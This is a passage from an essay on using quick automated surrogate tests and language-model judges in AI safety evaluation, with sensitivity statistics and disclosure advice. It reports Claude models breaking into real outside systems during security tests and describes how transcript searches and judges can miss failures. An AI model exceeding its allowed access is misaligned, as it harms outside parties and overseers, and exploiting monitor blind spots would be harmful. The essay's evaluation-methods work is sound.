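The best argument for quick surrogate tests is that without them, there would often be no test. When OpenAI updated its framework, it said that models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated evaluations can keep up while experts continue their in-depth testing. If every update needed a laboratory trial, releases would wait months or, more likely, nobody would run the trial.

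A search of Anthropic's records shows both the benefit and the danger of relying on a surrogate. During security tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems because of a misconfigured internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a quick automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed them only in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

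Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. People could never have read that many transcripts, so this is much better evidence than a small manual sample.

The search found all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence about whether the search would recognise a different kind of incident. Reviewing a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag would be a further check, though it could easily miss a handful of incidents.

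A surrogate is most likely to give false assurance when it replaces a more expensive test that would otherwise have been run. For example, if a developer cancels a laboratory study because of a low surrogate score, the study might have caught any failure the surrogate missed. When a surrogate covers cases that nobody would have tested, its misses leave the evaluator no worse off, as long as nobody treats the result as a clearance.

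### What to disclose and when to refit

Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions instead of trusting a verdict. For a surrogate, this takes little space. Here is an invented entry for a judge that graded a million replies:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the surrogate replaced | Human safety grades for single replies to English prompts |
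| Calibration models and date | Six models released from January to June 2026; judge fitted on July 1 |
| Sensitivity on known failures | 80 of 100 overall: 72 of 75 plain answers and 8 of 25 stories |
| Full evaluations | All 1,080 flagged replies (80 failures) and 28,920 random passed replies (none) |
| When to refit | A stronger target model, a new kind of failure, or ten errors in 100 random checks |

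The third row shows that this judge misses most of the harmful stories. The fourth row supports an upper limit of about 180 failures in a million, by the rule of three. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion and the conditions it needs, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. Here, "the model is safe" would become "the model gives harmful single replies to prompts like these at most 180 times in a million, with 95% confidence".

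Gautam and colleagues set similar requirements for safety scores from language-model judges. They report the rate of severe failures separately, because a high average can hide it, and they name both the judge and the auditor (the model that supplies the questions). Repeated runs also matter, because for models with normal safety training, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, while the average of nine runs typically differed by 0.9.

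Under their rules, changing the judge, the auditor, the scenarios or the settings creates a new instrument, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old one's. The same should hold for a surrogate. A developer who changes the judge's prompt needs new sensitivity figures, even if the new prompt seems better.

Surrogates also go out of date as the target models change. Running the full evaluation on a small random sample of cases for each new model can reveal this. If a surrogate was wrong on 5% of cases when its developers fitted it, and its error rate hasn't changed, a sample of 100 cases should contain about five errors, and ten or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. This sample is too small to reveal a drop in sensitivity to rare failures, so the evaluator also has to rerun the surrogate on the stored failures, adding each new one found in testing or after release.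 The evaluator has to refit the surrogate when it misses a kind of failure that it used to catch or has never seen, and should keep some of the stored failures out of the refitting to test the new version.
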